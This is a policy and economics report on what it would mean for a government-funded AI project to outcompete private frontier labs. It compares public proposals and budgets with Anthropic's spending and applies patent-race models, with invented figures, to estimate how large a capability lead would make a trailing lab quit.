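# What outcompeting private frontier labs would mean for a public AI project

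## Three things that outcompeting could mean

A public AI project is an AI developer funded and directed mainly by one or more governments. Private companies build nearly all of today's most capable AI models, and some advocates of a public project expect it to outcompete those companies without any law against their work. Outcompeting could mean that the public project builds more capable models than anyone else, that it wins the companies' customers, or that the companies give up training the most advanced models. One of these outcomes can occur without the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

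### Private labs and public projects

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. To train a model, a lab runs a very large calculation over text, code and practice tasks, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model gives useful output. The calculation needs specialised chips in large data centres, and this processing capacity is called compute. Frontier training means training runs meant to match or pass the most capable existing models. It does not include adapting a finished model to a field such as legal work, or selling access to it.

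Compute is the main expense. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion, and has committed to at least $542 billion in future spending on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Private frontier labs get their money from customers, investors or a parent company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used for the first time, by $3.9 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). OpenAI relies much more on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In 2026 it expects to use $45 billion more cash than it takes in, on revenue of about $35 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise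 run rate doubled’*). Google can pay for its lab out of its other businesses. These sources also overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini). A backer with that many ties to a lab may have reasons to keep it going that don't appear in the lab's accounts.

Whether a project is public depends on who pays and who decides, and both come in degrees. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) describes a "gradient of publicness" running from private to public. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* favours a private lab with shareholders in many countries, which still counts as private here. Some proposed public bodies may be useful but would not compete with private labs, because they would not build models. Chatham House points out, for example, that some advocates of an AI institution modelled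 on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many states fund jointly, want it to test other developers' systems.

### How to tell whether each has happened

A capability lead is the number of months a trailing developer needs to match the leader's best model. To measure it, an evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a target score, notes when each developer's model first reaches that score, and subtracts the dates. If a public project's model can repair 80 percent of a set of software faults in January and the best private model first does so in September, the project had an eight-month lead on that task, though the two models might be level at drafting contracts. Until September, the length of the lead can only be forecast, but it is at least the time elapsed since January. A claim that the project has outcompeted the labs in this sense should therefore name the tasks. It should also rest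 on more than one new model, since a single good release can put almost any developer ahead for a while.

The comparison also has to be between models at the same stage of release. Labs hold unreleased models stronger than those they sell, including some that their employees consider too dangerous to release, as Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Comparing a public project's internal model with the labs' products would overstate the project's lead.

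The lead also depends on what the leader makes available. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Either approach can save the follower much of the work the leader did. A public project that sells or gives away its best model may therefore gain users but shorten its lead.

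Market share can mean a developer's share of the sector's revenue or of its usage, and the two differ greatly. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, counts more than 11,900 customers that each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. They supplied 74 percent of its revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. A public project could win all 40 million smaller customers and hold a large share of usage, while Anthropic kept about three quarters of its revenue.

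A test of market share also needs to specify the market. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp in which Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, but a count of business customers leaves out households, schools and ministries. Revenue share can also mislead when one competitor charges nothing. Suppose that private labs sell $100 billion of AI services a year, and a free public model then draws away customers worth $40 billion. The labs' revenue falls to $60 billion, but they still have 100 percent of the sector's revenue because the public model has none. The test should therefore report revenue in dollars as well as shares.

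A lab exits frontier training when it decides to stop, whether or not the company survives. Identifying an exit requires tracking which labs stop and whether they later resume. If one of five close competitors leaves, the other four still compete. Observers also have to watch for longer than the usual gap between a lab's large training runs, or they will mistake an ordinary gap for an exit.

Bankruptcy is a poor sign that a lab has exited the market, because a buyer might well go on training models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national access to AI, describes frontier labs as commercially fragile. It predicts that a lab in trouble would more likely find a buyer than disappear, though its costs and pace of development would change.

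Whether a lab that exits stays out depends partly on how much it could earn by returning. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It argues that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can enter, split the revenue with the first and still cover its costs. By the same reasoning, a lab that had stopped would return once revenues grew or training became cheaper. The argument assumes an even split, but a lab returning with a much weaker model would probably get far less than half. How much less is one of the main points in dispute.

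Two hypothetical cases show that a public project can achieve one of the three outcomes without the others. In the first, a defence ministry trains the world's best model at a sealed site and lets only its own analysts use it. The ministry has a capability lead but no customers, and private labs have no reason to change their plans because they don't know the model exists. In the second, a group of governments gives away a model that is a year behind the best. It wins most of the usage because many students and small firms adopt it, but banks and software companies keep paying private labs for something better, and the labs keep training models.

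A lab might also stop frontier training, license a public project's model, adapt it for hospitals and keep all its customers. Forethought suggests deliberately designing a similar arrangement. A central project would do only the initial bulk training and the safety tests, and would have to share models near the best available with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Private labs could also exit without the public project being ahead, because investors who expect a heavily subsidised rival could withdraw before it has trained anything.

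### Which purpose needs which outcome

Much of the safety case for a public project is that it could have more time to work on safety. Private labs have an incentive to beat competitors and gain market share, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that this pressure may lead them to let development get ahead of safeguards. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes the remedy as a single project so far ahead that it can take its time on safety when it needs to, without a small rival that cuts corners catching up. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* calls for at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development for the same reason, and says that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

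To delay for safety work and still be ahead afterward, a public project needs either every close rival to drop out or a lead longer than the delay. A project with an eight-month lead that spends six months on safety work has about two months left, if its rivals keep their pace. Market share doesn't help and may hurt, because a project with customers to keep has the same reason to hurry as a company.

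*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) illustrates how much time is at stake. In its economic model, three racing labs pass through the takeoff period, when AI capability climbs steeply, in 18 months, while a common rule for all of them would stretch it to 69 months. These numbers are only illustrative, because the model assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research. The slower pace comes from a rule that binds everyone, which a public project does not provide by joining the race and displacing nobody.

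Forethought adds that competitors also scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and that regulation might temper a race while several labs remain. If private labs left the field, some useful pressure would disappear along with the harmful pressure.

Sovereignty is a less demanding goal. A government that fears dependence on foreign suppliers needs assured access, meaning a good enough model that it can keep running if a supplier withdraws, raises its prices or fails. The model need not be the world's best, and no private lab has to stop. CFG, a European think tank, makes assured access part of its case for a shared European project, which would give the continent the infrastructure to build its own frontier models. Even this goal may be hard to reach. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) observes that countries such as Canada, Germany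 and Japan have struggled to field competitive AI products despite substantial public and private investment.

To raise public revenue, the project needs a share of the market's revenue. A share of usage alone would cost it money, because every answer to a user consumes compute. Advocates have often been vague about this, and Brundage calls commercialisation a key question but leaves it open.

The purposes also conflict. High prices would bring in public money, but they would let private labs undercut the project, which gives those labs a reason to keep training. Cheap access for everyone would weaken the project's lead. Forethought proposes limiting a leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. It also expects a lone project to give the public less access than competing labs would, since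 competition pushes developers to sell better products sooner and for less. An advocate who wants private labs to leave the frontier and the public to have wide access has to explain what would replace that competitive pressure.

### Whose labs stop, and why

A public project may displace firms in the countries that pay for it and leave foreign ones untouched. For example, a project funded by several European states, with subsidised prices and strong support for local languages, might draw customers and engineers away from Europe's own labs until those labs gave up frontier training, while American and Chinese labs carried on as before. That would leave Europe with fewer frontier developers and would not slow the race.

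The difficulty is greater for a national project in a leading country. If every American lab stopped, Chinese labs would remain. Forethought finds it unclear whether a single American project would widen the American lead by pooling compute or narrow it by prompting China to centralise too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also warns that other states might respond to a national project by racing. Anyone who claims that private labs would exit therefore has to specify which countries' labs they mean.

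The meaning of outcompeting also depends on why private labs stop frontier training. In a competitive exit, a lab stops because training is no longer profitable, though it remains legally free to train and able to buy compute. In an imposed exit, a government bans frontier training, buys the lab, or binds it by contract. The United States may already have the tools to impose an exit. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel companies to accept contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that used these powers to monopolise the inputs to training could prevent private labs from training without formally banning it.

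Some cases fall between these categories. A public project that uses taxpayers' money to sell below cost or outbid private labs for chips is still competing, but one that gets the chips by government order is not. Threats are harder to classify. Brundage suggests that companies might join a pooled project partly to avoid being regulated out of existence or nationalised, and a lab that stops training for that reason has not lost in the market. If a lab would have kept training had the government withdrawn the order, the offer or the threat, its exit is no evidence that a public project can succeed without a ban.

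Assessing competitive exit requires evidence on two questions. One is how large the lead margin is, meaning the smallest capability lead at which a follower does better by exiting than by continuing. This margin depends heavily on the second-place value, which is what a follower can still earn if it never overtakes the leader. The other question is whether investors would keep funding labs that trail a public leader. A lab whose customers cover its costs could keep operating for years even if it disappointed its investors. OpenAI has much less room to disappoint them. Dina reported that it expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027 and was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in December 2026.

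## What public projects and proposals say they want

The governments now funding AI projects mostly want to catch up with private labs, depend on them less, or use their models for public problems such as scientific research. None of the main projects in Europe, South Korea or the United States has the stated aim of overtaking the leading labs, and the European and Korean ones are far too small to do it. The philosopher Will MacAskill has proposed a detailed plan for a public project that would stay ahead of everyone. The plan includes a ban on rival training runs.

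### A plan for staying ahead

MacAskill's plan, which Forethought published in January 2026 as work in progress, would set up an organisation of governments modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus some countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The US would hold 52 percent of the shares and votes. Companies could buy shares but could not vote.

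The organisation would pay one or more existing labs (MacAskill suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) to build AGI, with training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries that agreed to stop frontier training would get shares, cheap but restricted access to the models, and the right to trade in AI products. Countries that refused would lose that trade.

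MacAskill wants the larger runs partly to make companies keen to work on the project, but mainly to put it decisively ahead, so that it could slow down at crucial moments. If the runs did that, private labs might give up without being ordered to, and the ban would be unnecessary. Whether the labs would give up depends a good deal on how long a lead the runs would give the project.

A rough estimate of the project's lead assumes that it and the labs use equally good methods, and that the labs' largest runs grow by a factor of g each year. If the project's run is k times larger than the labs' largest, the labs need ln k / ln g years to reach the same size (ln is the natural logarithm). Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate in CFG's *CERN for AI* that the largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010, which is growth of nearly sixfold a year.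 At that pace, a run 3 times larger would give the project a lead of about seven months, and a run 10 times larger about sixteen. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the same runs would give leads of twelve and twenty-five months.

These figures probably overstate the project's advantage. The labs would improve their methods while catching up, so they could match the project's model with a smaller training run than the project used.

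A seven-month lead would leave room for one pause of a few months, perhaps two. To renew that lead, the project would have to outspend the labs by the same factor in every generation of models. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and thinks it might be politically hard to put even that much into one project, let alone $10 trillion. Governments have some advantages that money alone doesn't buy. They can commission power plants, waive planning and environmental rules, and promise years ahead to buy very large numbers of chips. The ban would still save the project a lot of money, because the project would then only need to stay ahead of labs outside the member countries.

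MacAskill also wants things from a monopoly that a lead can't provide, such as the ability to forbid especially dangerous uses of AI. A public leader can refuse to sell a dangerous capability, but a private lab seven months behind could sell it seven months later. The plan also uses contractors, and a lab that trained the project's models would learn how to build them. Without a ban, it could use that knowledge in its own next training run. Members could also hardly ask other countries to stop frontier training while their own companies continued.

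MacAskill's plan aims for a capability lead and for the labs' exit from frontier training, but it would impose that exit by law. It therefore doesn't support the idea that a public project can drive the labs out by competition alone, though it doesn't rule that out either. If the larger runs had already made private training pointless, the ban would barely affect the labs, so it could simply be insurance. MacAskill says that most of the benefit comes from a monopoly that is either "de facto or de jure", and he presents the whole scheme tentatively.

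### Projects that aim to catch up

*CERN for AI* is the best-known European proposal for building frontier models with public money. Juijn and colleagues ask for €30 to 35 billion over three years, which they consider too much for any single European government or company. The money would pay for one central site for researchers and one to five computing sites. The project's core mission would be to make AI trustworthy by funding several lines of research at once, because they describe trustworthiness as an unsolved scientific problem.

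In this report's terms, the proposal aims for rough parity in capability rather than a lead. In its subtitle, the proposal promises the EU a "seat at the table". It does not aim to make private labs stop, and would probably increase their number, since one of its purposes is to help European start-ups grow by letting them build on the project's research. Private companies could also help fund it, after screening.

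*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the South Korean government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) from 2027 in a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. Those models trail the best American ones, so Korea could meet its target and still be behind the frontier.

The Korean project grew out of a competition that began in 2025, in which the government gave chips to several national teams and eliminated the weaker ones in rounds. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the eliminations had stigmatized the losers. When the ministry asked the remaining companies what it would take to compete at the frontier, they said the country would have to pool its resources. The two finalists can now either join the pooled project or adapt their own models for particular industries. Some Korean companies may therefore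 stop training their own frontier models because of a public project, but the project would have absorbed them, and labs in other countries would be under no pressure to do the same.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is harder to classify because descriptions of its purpose differ. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support. The launch statement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a laboratory that would work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, starting in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding. But Le Fil IA's *Sept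 pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory for new kinds of AI architecture, such as models of the physical world.

These aims call for different uses of computing power. A laboratory trying to match today's best language models would need most of its computing power for a few enormous training runs. One looking for a new architecture could run many small experiments, and might find something that larger competitors had missed. The second strategy suits EFAI's budget much better, but it is unlikely to produce a lasting capability lead because EFAI is meant to do open research. If EFAI published a better design, private labs could try it on far more chips than EFAI has.

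### What the budgets could buy

Governments can announce any ambition, so their budgets are better evidence of what they expect to achieve. EFAI's budget is small. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. The participating states have not yet agreed how much each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*.

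The figure for computing power is 100 million GPU-hours a year (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models). It comes from Le Fil IA, a news site that publishes articles written by AI agents without human review, so it needs some caution. That much computing power equals about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year. If EFAI could use the whole year's allowance in three months, it would have about 46,000 chips for that time.

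EFAI's chips would be enough for serious work. Juijn and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 chips of the generation due in 2024. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 chips in a single cluster in 2024. EFAI's chips would also be spread across supercomputers in several countries, and a large training run works best when its chips are close together.

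It is also unclear whether governments are EFAI's main funders, because that depends on how one prices the supercomputer time they contribute. Most of the cash EFAI has announced is private. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, though, the states' supercomputer time would be worth €200 million a year, slightly more than the private partners' cash.

Korea would spend 3.9 trillion won of the project's budget on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the remaining 800 billion won on training data. That is about $290,000 per chip, which presumably must also cover servers, buildings and electricity. Participating companies must match the state's investment. If they match it won for won, the project will have about $7 billion.

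Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, the best available figure for comparison with a private lab. At that rate, EFAI's €1 billion would last less than three weeks (at $1.14 to the euro). The Korean state's investment would last eight weeks, or about sixteen with the matching funds. The three-year budget in *CERN for AI* would last eighteen to twenty-one months.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Anthropic uses part of its compute to answer customers' requests. A public project with few customers could put nearly all of its chips into research and training. If half of Anthropic's compute served customers, the *CERN for AI* budget of roughly $11 to 13 billion a year would slightly exceed what was left. EFAI and the Korean project would still be far behind. The private figure is also rising quickly. Anthropic's commitments to future compute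 and infrastructure, at least $542 billion, are about 14 to 16 times the whole *CERN for AI* budget.

*CERN for AI* also shows how quickly such a budget goes out of date. It estimated that €30 to 35 billion over three years would buy competitive infrastructure. At the time, Microsoft was aiming to have 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024, while the EU's public supercomputers had about 32,000, most of them older. OpenAI alone spent $34 billion in 2025, about as much as the lower end of that three-year budget.

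By contrast, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which another group of European experts wrote between May and September, considers a European frontier project but concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models. Its reason is the "extremely high costs" of a successful frontier project. Based on Anthropic's figures, matching the company's compute spending at the second-quarter rate would take about $22 billion a year. A project that began now would probably have to spend more than that for several years to close the gap.

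The table compares the proposals and projects with Anthropic. The times in the money column show how long each sum would cover Anthropic's compute spending at its second-quarter rate.

| Project or proposal | Stated aim | Money | Computing power | Role of private labs | Meaning of outcompeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's international project | AGI under the control of several governments | No fixed budget | Training runs 3 or 10 times larger than otherwise | Contractors, with a ban on outside frontier training | Capability lead and imposed exit |
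| *CERN for AI* | Competitive and trustworthy European models | €30–35 billion over three years (18–21 months) | One to five computing sites | Co-funders and users of the research | Capability, at parity |
| *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | Guaranteed access to frontier AI | Favours access because a frontier project costs so much | Mainly foreign labs' | Suppliers | None |
| EFAI | New architectures and less dependence on foreign providers | Over €1 billion (under 3 weeks) | 100 million GPU-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips | Private partners supply most of the cash | Capability, perhaps in a new kind of model |
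| South Korea's frontier project | A model to rival leading Chinese open-weight ones | 4.7 trillion won from the state (8 weeks), plus matching funds | 10,000 Vera Rubin chips | Builders and co-investors | Capability, as a follower |
| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge | A large, open European model | Support mainly in computing time | EU public supercomputers | Contestants | Capability, within Europe |
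| US Genesis Mission | Faster scientific research | Department of Energy programmes | National laboratories' supercomputers | Suppliers and partners | None |
| Anthropic, for comparison | Frontier models for sale | $5.6 billion on compute in one quarter | Rented largely from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | – | – |

### Governments as customers and backers of private labs

In most of these schemes the government pays private labs or gives them something they need, probably mainly because the labs already employ the people who know how to train frontier models. Juijn and colleagues note that companies such as Google DeepMind have offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares, which few public employers could match. MacAskill also worries that the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project. Hiring a lab as a contractor avoids much of this recruiting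 problem.

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The US Department of Energy runs it, using the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data to speed up research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to work with the department on it. The government isn't trying to replace their general-purpose models, and if its scientists come to rely on those models, the companies will gain a large customer.

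European governments support private developers in other ways. In the European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, European teams bid to train a large open model on public supercomputers. The EU is also offering €10 billion to companies that build seven AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission hopes to attract another €20 billion of private money (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). One gigafactory would have almost nine times as many chips as EFAI could keep running. But governments have committed only about €1 billion so far, and the chips will be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

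Public contracts can affect whether private labs leave the frontier. Suppose a lab in third place spends $10 billion a year on frontier training and earns $9 billion from the models. On those figures alone, it should stop. A public contract that brings in $2 billion more than it costs to fulfil would turn the loss into a profit, so the lab would continue. A government that buys from several labs to avoid depending on one may therefore keep trailing labs at the frontier. That could be a sensible way to secure its supply of AI, but it works against any plan to reduce the number of labs competing there.

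A government could instead use the contract to bar its contractor from doing frontier training of its own. This exit would be imposed and would last only as long as the contract. The contractor would keep its staff and knowledge and could quickly start again afterwards. If the project chose one lab out of three, the other two would have no such obligation and would still need a reason to stop, such as MacAskill's ban.

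Korea has chosen to take equity, which Ryu explained would let the public share in the returns. The government would then have a financial interest in the model's commercial success, and so in its market share.

### The case for smaller, specialised efforts

A government that can't afford to build frontier models can still fund useful AI. In September 2026, nineteen EU countries announced a joint programme for industrial AI. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that more than €10 billion will go into it, about ten times EFAI's initial funding. A manufacturer that wants to predict when its machines will break down may need a model that is accurate for those machines, and may not need one that can also prove theorems.

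Small projects are cheap enough for a government to run several. Korea planned to give its two finalists 1,000 chips each throughout 2027, or just under 9 million GPU-hours each. EFAI's annual allowance would cover eleven teams of that size. If most of them failed, the public would still lose much less than on one failed attempt at the frontier. The successful ones would also train engineers, and the Korean ministry expects its larger project to use the technology and talent from its smaller one.

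Public researchers can also reach users without building their own business. The Swiss model Apertus comes from two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, reports that the Swiss technology company Proton now offers Apertus 1.5 in its AI assistant, which gives the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use. Proton gains another model to offer its customers, and the arrangement can work without either side beating OpenAI.

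One main objection to specialised models is that general-purpose models keep improving, and one may overtake a specialised model soon after the public has paid for it. This is most likely in fields where the relevant data are public, and least likely where a hospital or a manufacturer has data that the frontier labs can't get.

The other objection is that many specialised models are built on a general model that somebody else trained. A country that adapts foreign open-weight models relies on foreign developers to keep releasing them. If the releases stop, the country can still run the versions it has already downloaded, but they will fall further behind newer models.

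## How large a lead makes a follower quit in theory

A public project that hoped to push private labs out by staying ahead of them would need to know how large a lead is enough. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s in models of patent races, where several firms pay for research and the first to finish gets most or all of the reward. In some of these models any lead makes the follower quit, while in others the follower keeps going however far behind it is. The result depends largely on whether the follower can still overtake the leader and what it earns if it never does.

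### Why a tiny lead can be enough

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race that the follower abandons immediately, however short the leader's head start. Two firms pay the same amount per month for research, and neither can speed up. The longer a firm has worked on the problem, the more likely it is to make the discovery in any given month. A firm alone in the race would expect a profit, but if both stayed until one succeeded, both would expect a loss.

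Suppose the leader started one month before the follower, and a firm with 30 months' experience would just break even against an equally experienced rival that never quit (these numbers are invented). At about month 30, the leader has done enough of the unprofitable early work that it does better to stay even if the follower never leaves. The follower, with only 29 months' experience, now faces a rival that is certain to stay, so it expects a loss and quits.

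Both firms can work this out at the start. The leader has no reason to give up before month 30, because it will soon be the only firm left. The follower has no reason to pay for 29 months of research and then quit, so it never starts.

The follower in this model quits even though it could still win. Discovery is partly luck, so a firm one month behind has almost the same chance as the leader. But the follower can never become the favourite, so it can never force the leader to quit, and that is why it drops out.

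This result holds only if the market is too small for two firms. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if both firms could make money by staying to the end, each would do research regardless of what the other did, so a head start wouldn't deter either of them. They also assume that a firm that stops can't come back, but an AI lab that stops training could start again later.

### Leapfrogging and hidden progress

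The result also fails if the follower can overtake the leader. In a second model, Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. A firm with less experience may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, perhaps putting it far enough ahead to make the former leader quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower may leave at the start, compete until a certain date and then leave, or stay throughout unless the leader finishes the first stage early. Firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a follower leaves only when the gap is large enough, so the lead margin is greater than zero.

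AI research is probably closer to this second model. A lab that trails with today's methods might be the first to find a better one. A public project's larger training runs would give it more experience with existing methods, but a private lab could still find a new one.

In the third model, firms advance by zero, one or two steps in each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each firm learns what its rival did only after the period ends. If the leader always took one step at a time to save money, a follower one step behind could take two and draw level before the leader noticed. The leader therefore sometimes takes two steps, and the follower sometimes quits and sometimes keeps competing. A follower two steps behind can't draw level within one period, so it quits, and the leader continues one step at a time.

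The critical gap in this model is roughly the distance a follower can make up before the leader notices. If the leader notices in half the time, the critical gap is half as large. If firms could watch one another continuously, a tiny lead would again be enough to make the follower quit.

AI labs can hide much of their progress because they use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay between development and deployment in a model of AI firms that have agreed to limit their pace. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Similarly, if a private lab can work for six months before outsiders see the results, a public project needs a lead larger than a determined lab could make up in that time. Rules requiring labs to report their large training runs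 might therefore reduce the lead a public project needs.

### How hard leaders and followers try

A lead can also be large enough to make a follower quit for reasons that have little to do with distance. In Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, two players take turns to pay for progress toward a finishing line, with no luck involved. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Which player wins depends on how far each has to go, how much each values the prize, how efficiently each makes progress and how heavily each discounts the future. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, adds that the player further from the line can still make its rival give up if it wants the prize much more, because the rival knows that any reasonable effort would be outdone.

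A government might benefit from this. If it valued being first at several times what a company could earn from it, and everyone believed the government would pay whatever that took, private labs might quit before the public project had caught up with them. Convincing everyone would be the hard part, since budgets as small as EFAI's and Korea's don't suggest a willingness to outspend anyone.

When luck matters, followers may slow down without quitting. Harris and Vickers added uncertainty to the race in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. In one model in Vickers' thesis, which resembles a tug-of-war, the first player to get a set number of stages ahead wins the prize. Effort falls sharply once someone has a lead, and the leader will very probably win, but both players keep making some effort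 to the end. A laboratory test, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the theory only limited support.

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, work out when a follower would quit. Their race has two equally difficult stages, and each firm chooses how fast to work. When a firm is one stage behind, its next breakthrough can only bring it level with the leader, so it quits if being level is worth less than the lowest average cost of a breakthrough.

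Being level is worth less than half the prize, because each firm has at best an even chance of winning and both spend heavily in the final stage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cheapest way to make a breakthrough costs $20 billion on average, keeping a lab open costs $10 billion a year, research costs rise with the square of research speed, and the interest rate is 10 percent. With a $60 billion prize, being level is worth about $16 billion, which is less than the breakthrough costs, so the follower quits. The follower stays if the prize is $100 billion, because being level is then worth about $31 billion.

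Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race over a wide range of costs and prizes. A firm that fell behind was most likely to quit if fixed costs were high, the prize was small, firms discounted the future heavily or speeding up was expensive. A follower that stayed in the race never increased its effort in the simulations, although they show that in theory it could. If it caught up, both firms increased their effort.

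They also find that a leader can keep a follower from quitting by licensing its results, which lets the follower go straight to the final stage without paying for the first. A public project that published its training methods or released its best model's parameters would do much the same for private labs, at no charge.

In most of these models, the only prize comes at the end. In Konrad and Kovenock (2006), *Multi-battle contests*, players may also win a prize in each smaller contest within the race, and even a large lead doesn't fully discourage the player behind. AI labs earn money from each generation of AI models, so a trailing lab may have good reason to carry on even if it has little hope of coming first.

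### A rule for quitting

A simple rule brings that income into the decision. Let W be what the follower will earn if it overtakes the leader, S the second-place value (what it earns if it never does), C what it still has to spend on frontier training, and p its chance of overtaking. Continuing is then worth

pW + (1 − p)S − C.

If quitting is worth nothing, the follower quits when this sum is negative, which is when

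p < (C − S) / (W − S).

The numerator is the follower's loss if it stays and comes second, and the denominator is how much more it earns by overtaking. If S is at least as large as C, the follower loses nothing by coming second, so no lead is long enough to make it quit.

To express the rule in months, we also need to know how the follower's chance of winning, p, falls as the lead grows. Nobody has measured this. Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.5 exp(−L/6), where L is the capability lead in months. The follower then has an even chance when it is level with the leader, and its chance halves about every four months of lead.

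Now suppose that the follower would have to spend another $20 billion, and would earn $200 billion by overtaking or $15 billion in second place. These numbers are invented too. The follower quits if its chance of overtaking is below 5/185, or 2.7 percent, which gives a lead margin of about 17.5 months. The margin is this long because the follower would get back $15 billion of its $20 billion even if it failed, so it is risking $5 billion for a chance at another $185 billion.

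### What price and access policy can do

A public leader could reduce the value of second place, S, by selling its model at cost. Customers would then pay very little for a worse private model. If S fell from $15 billion to $2 billion, the follower would quit if its chance of winning were below 9.1 percent, and the lead margin would be about 10 months.

Cheap public access would probably reduce the value of winning as well. A lab that overtook the project would still compete with a slightly weaker model sold at cost, so it could charge only for the difference in quality. If W also fell, to $100 billion, the margin would be about 6 months.

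| Invented case ($ billion) | Cost C | Value of overtaking W | Second-place value S | Follower quits if its chance is below | Lead margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader charges commercial prices | 20 | 200 | 15 | 2.7% | 17.5 months |
| Leader sells at cost | 20 | 200 | 2 | 9.1% | 10 months |
| Leader sells at cost, and overtaking is worth less | 20 | 100 | 2 | 18.4% | 6 months |
| Government contracts cover the follower's costs | 20 | 200 | 20 | – | No lead suffices |

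If training runs grow nearly sixfold a year, as assumed earlier, the project needs a run about 13 times larger than the labs' largest to lead by 17.5 months. It needs one between four and five times larger to lead by 10 months, and about two and a half times larger to lead by 6 months. In this example, selling at cost does as much to make the follower quit as tripling the size of the project's training runs.

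Price matters most when second place nearly pays for itself. The margin is 17.5 months at S = 15, about 23 at S = 18, and about 27 at S = 19. Even modest public contracts like those discussed earlier could therefore undo a large and expensive lead. By the same reasoning, the sealed defence project would need a longer lead than a project that sold its model, because it would not reduce the follower's sales.

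Selling at cost also makes distillation cheaper. Suppose the project has a 12-month lead and its low prices mean that a 10-month lead is enough to make a follower quit. The follower should quit, but if it can catch up four months sooner by training on the public model's outputs, the lead is effectively 8 months and it stays. The project would be best able to drive labs out by combining low prices for ordinary customers, strong protection against distillation, and secrecy about its methods. Many supporters of public AI would dislike the secrecy, which also conflicts with the open research that EFAI plans.

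The project could also make quitting more attractive. If a lab could earn $5 billion by stopping frontier training and instead adapting and selling the public model, continuing would have to be worth more than $5 billion instead of more than zero. With commercial prices, the threshold would rise to 10/185, or 5.4 percent, and the margin would fall from 17.5 months to a little over 13. A licence for the finished product therefore has the opposite effect to Grossman and Shapiro's licence for research results.

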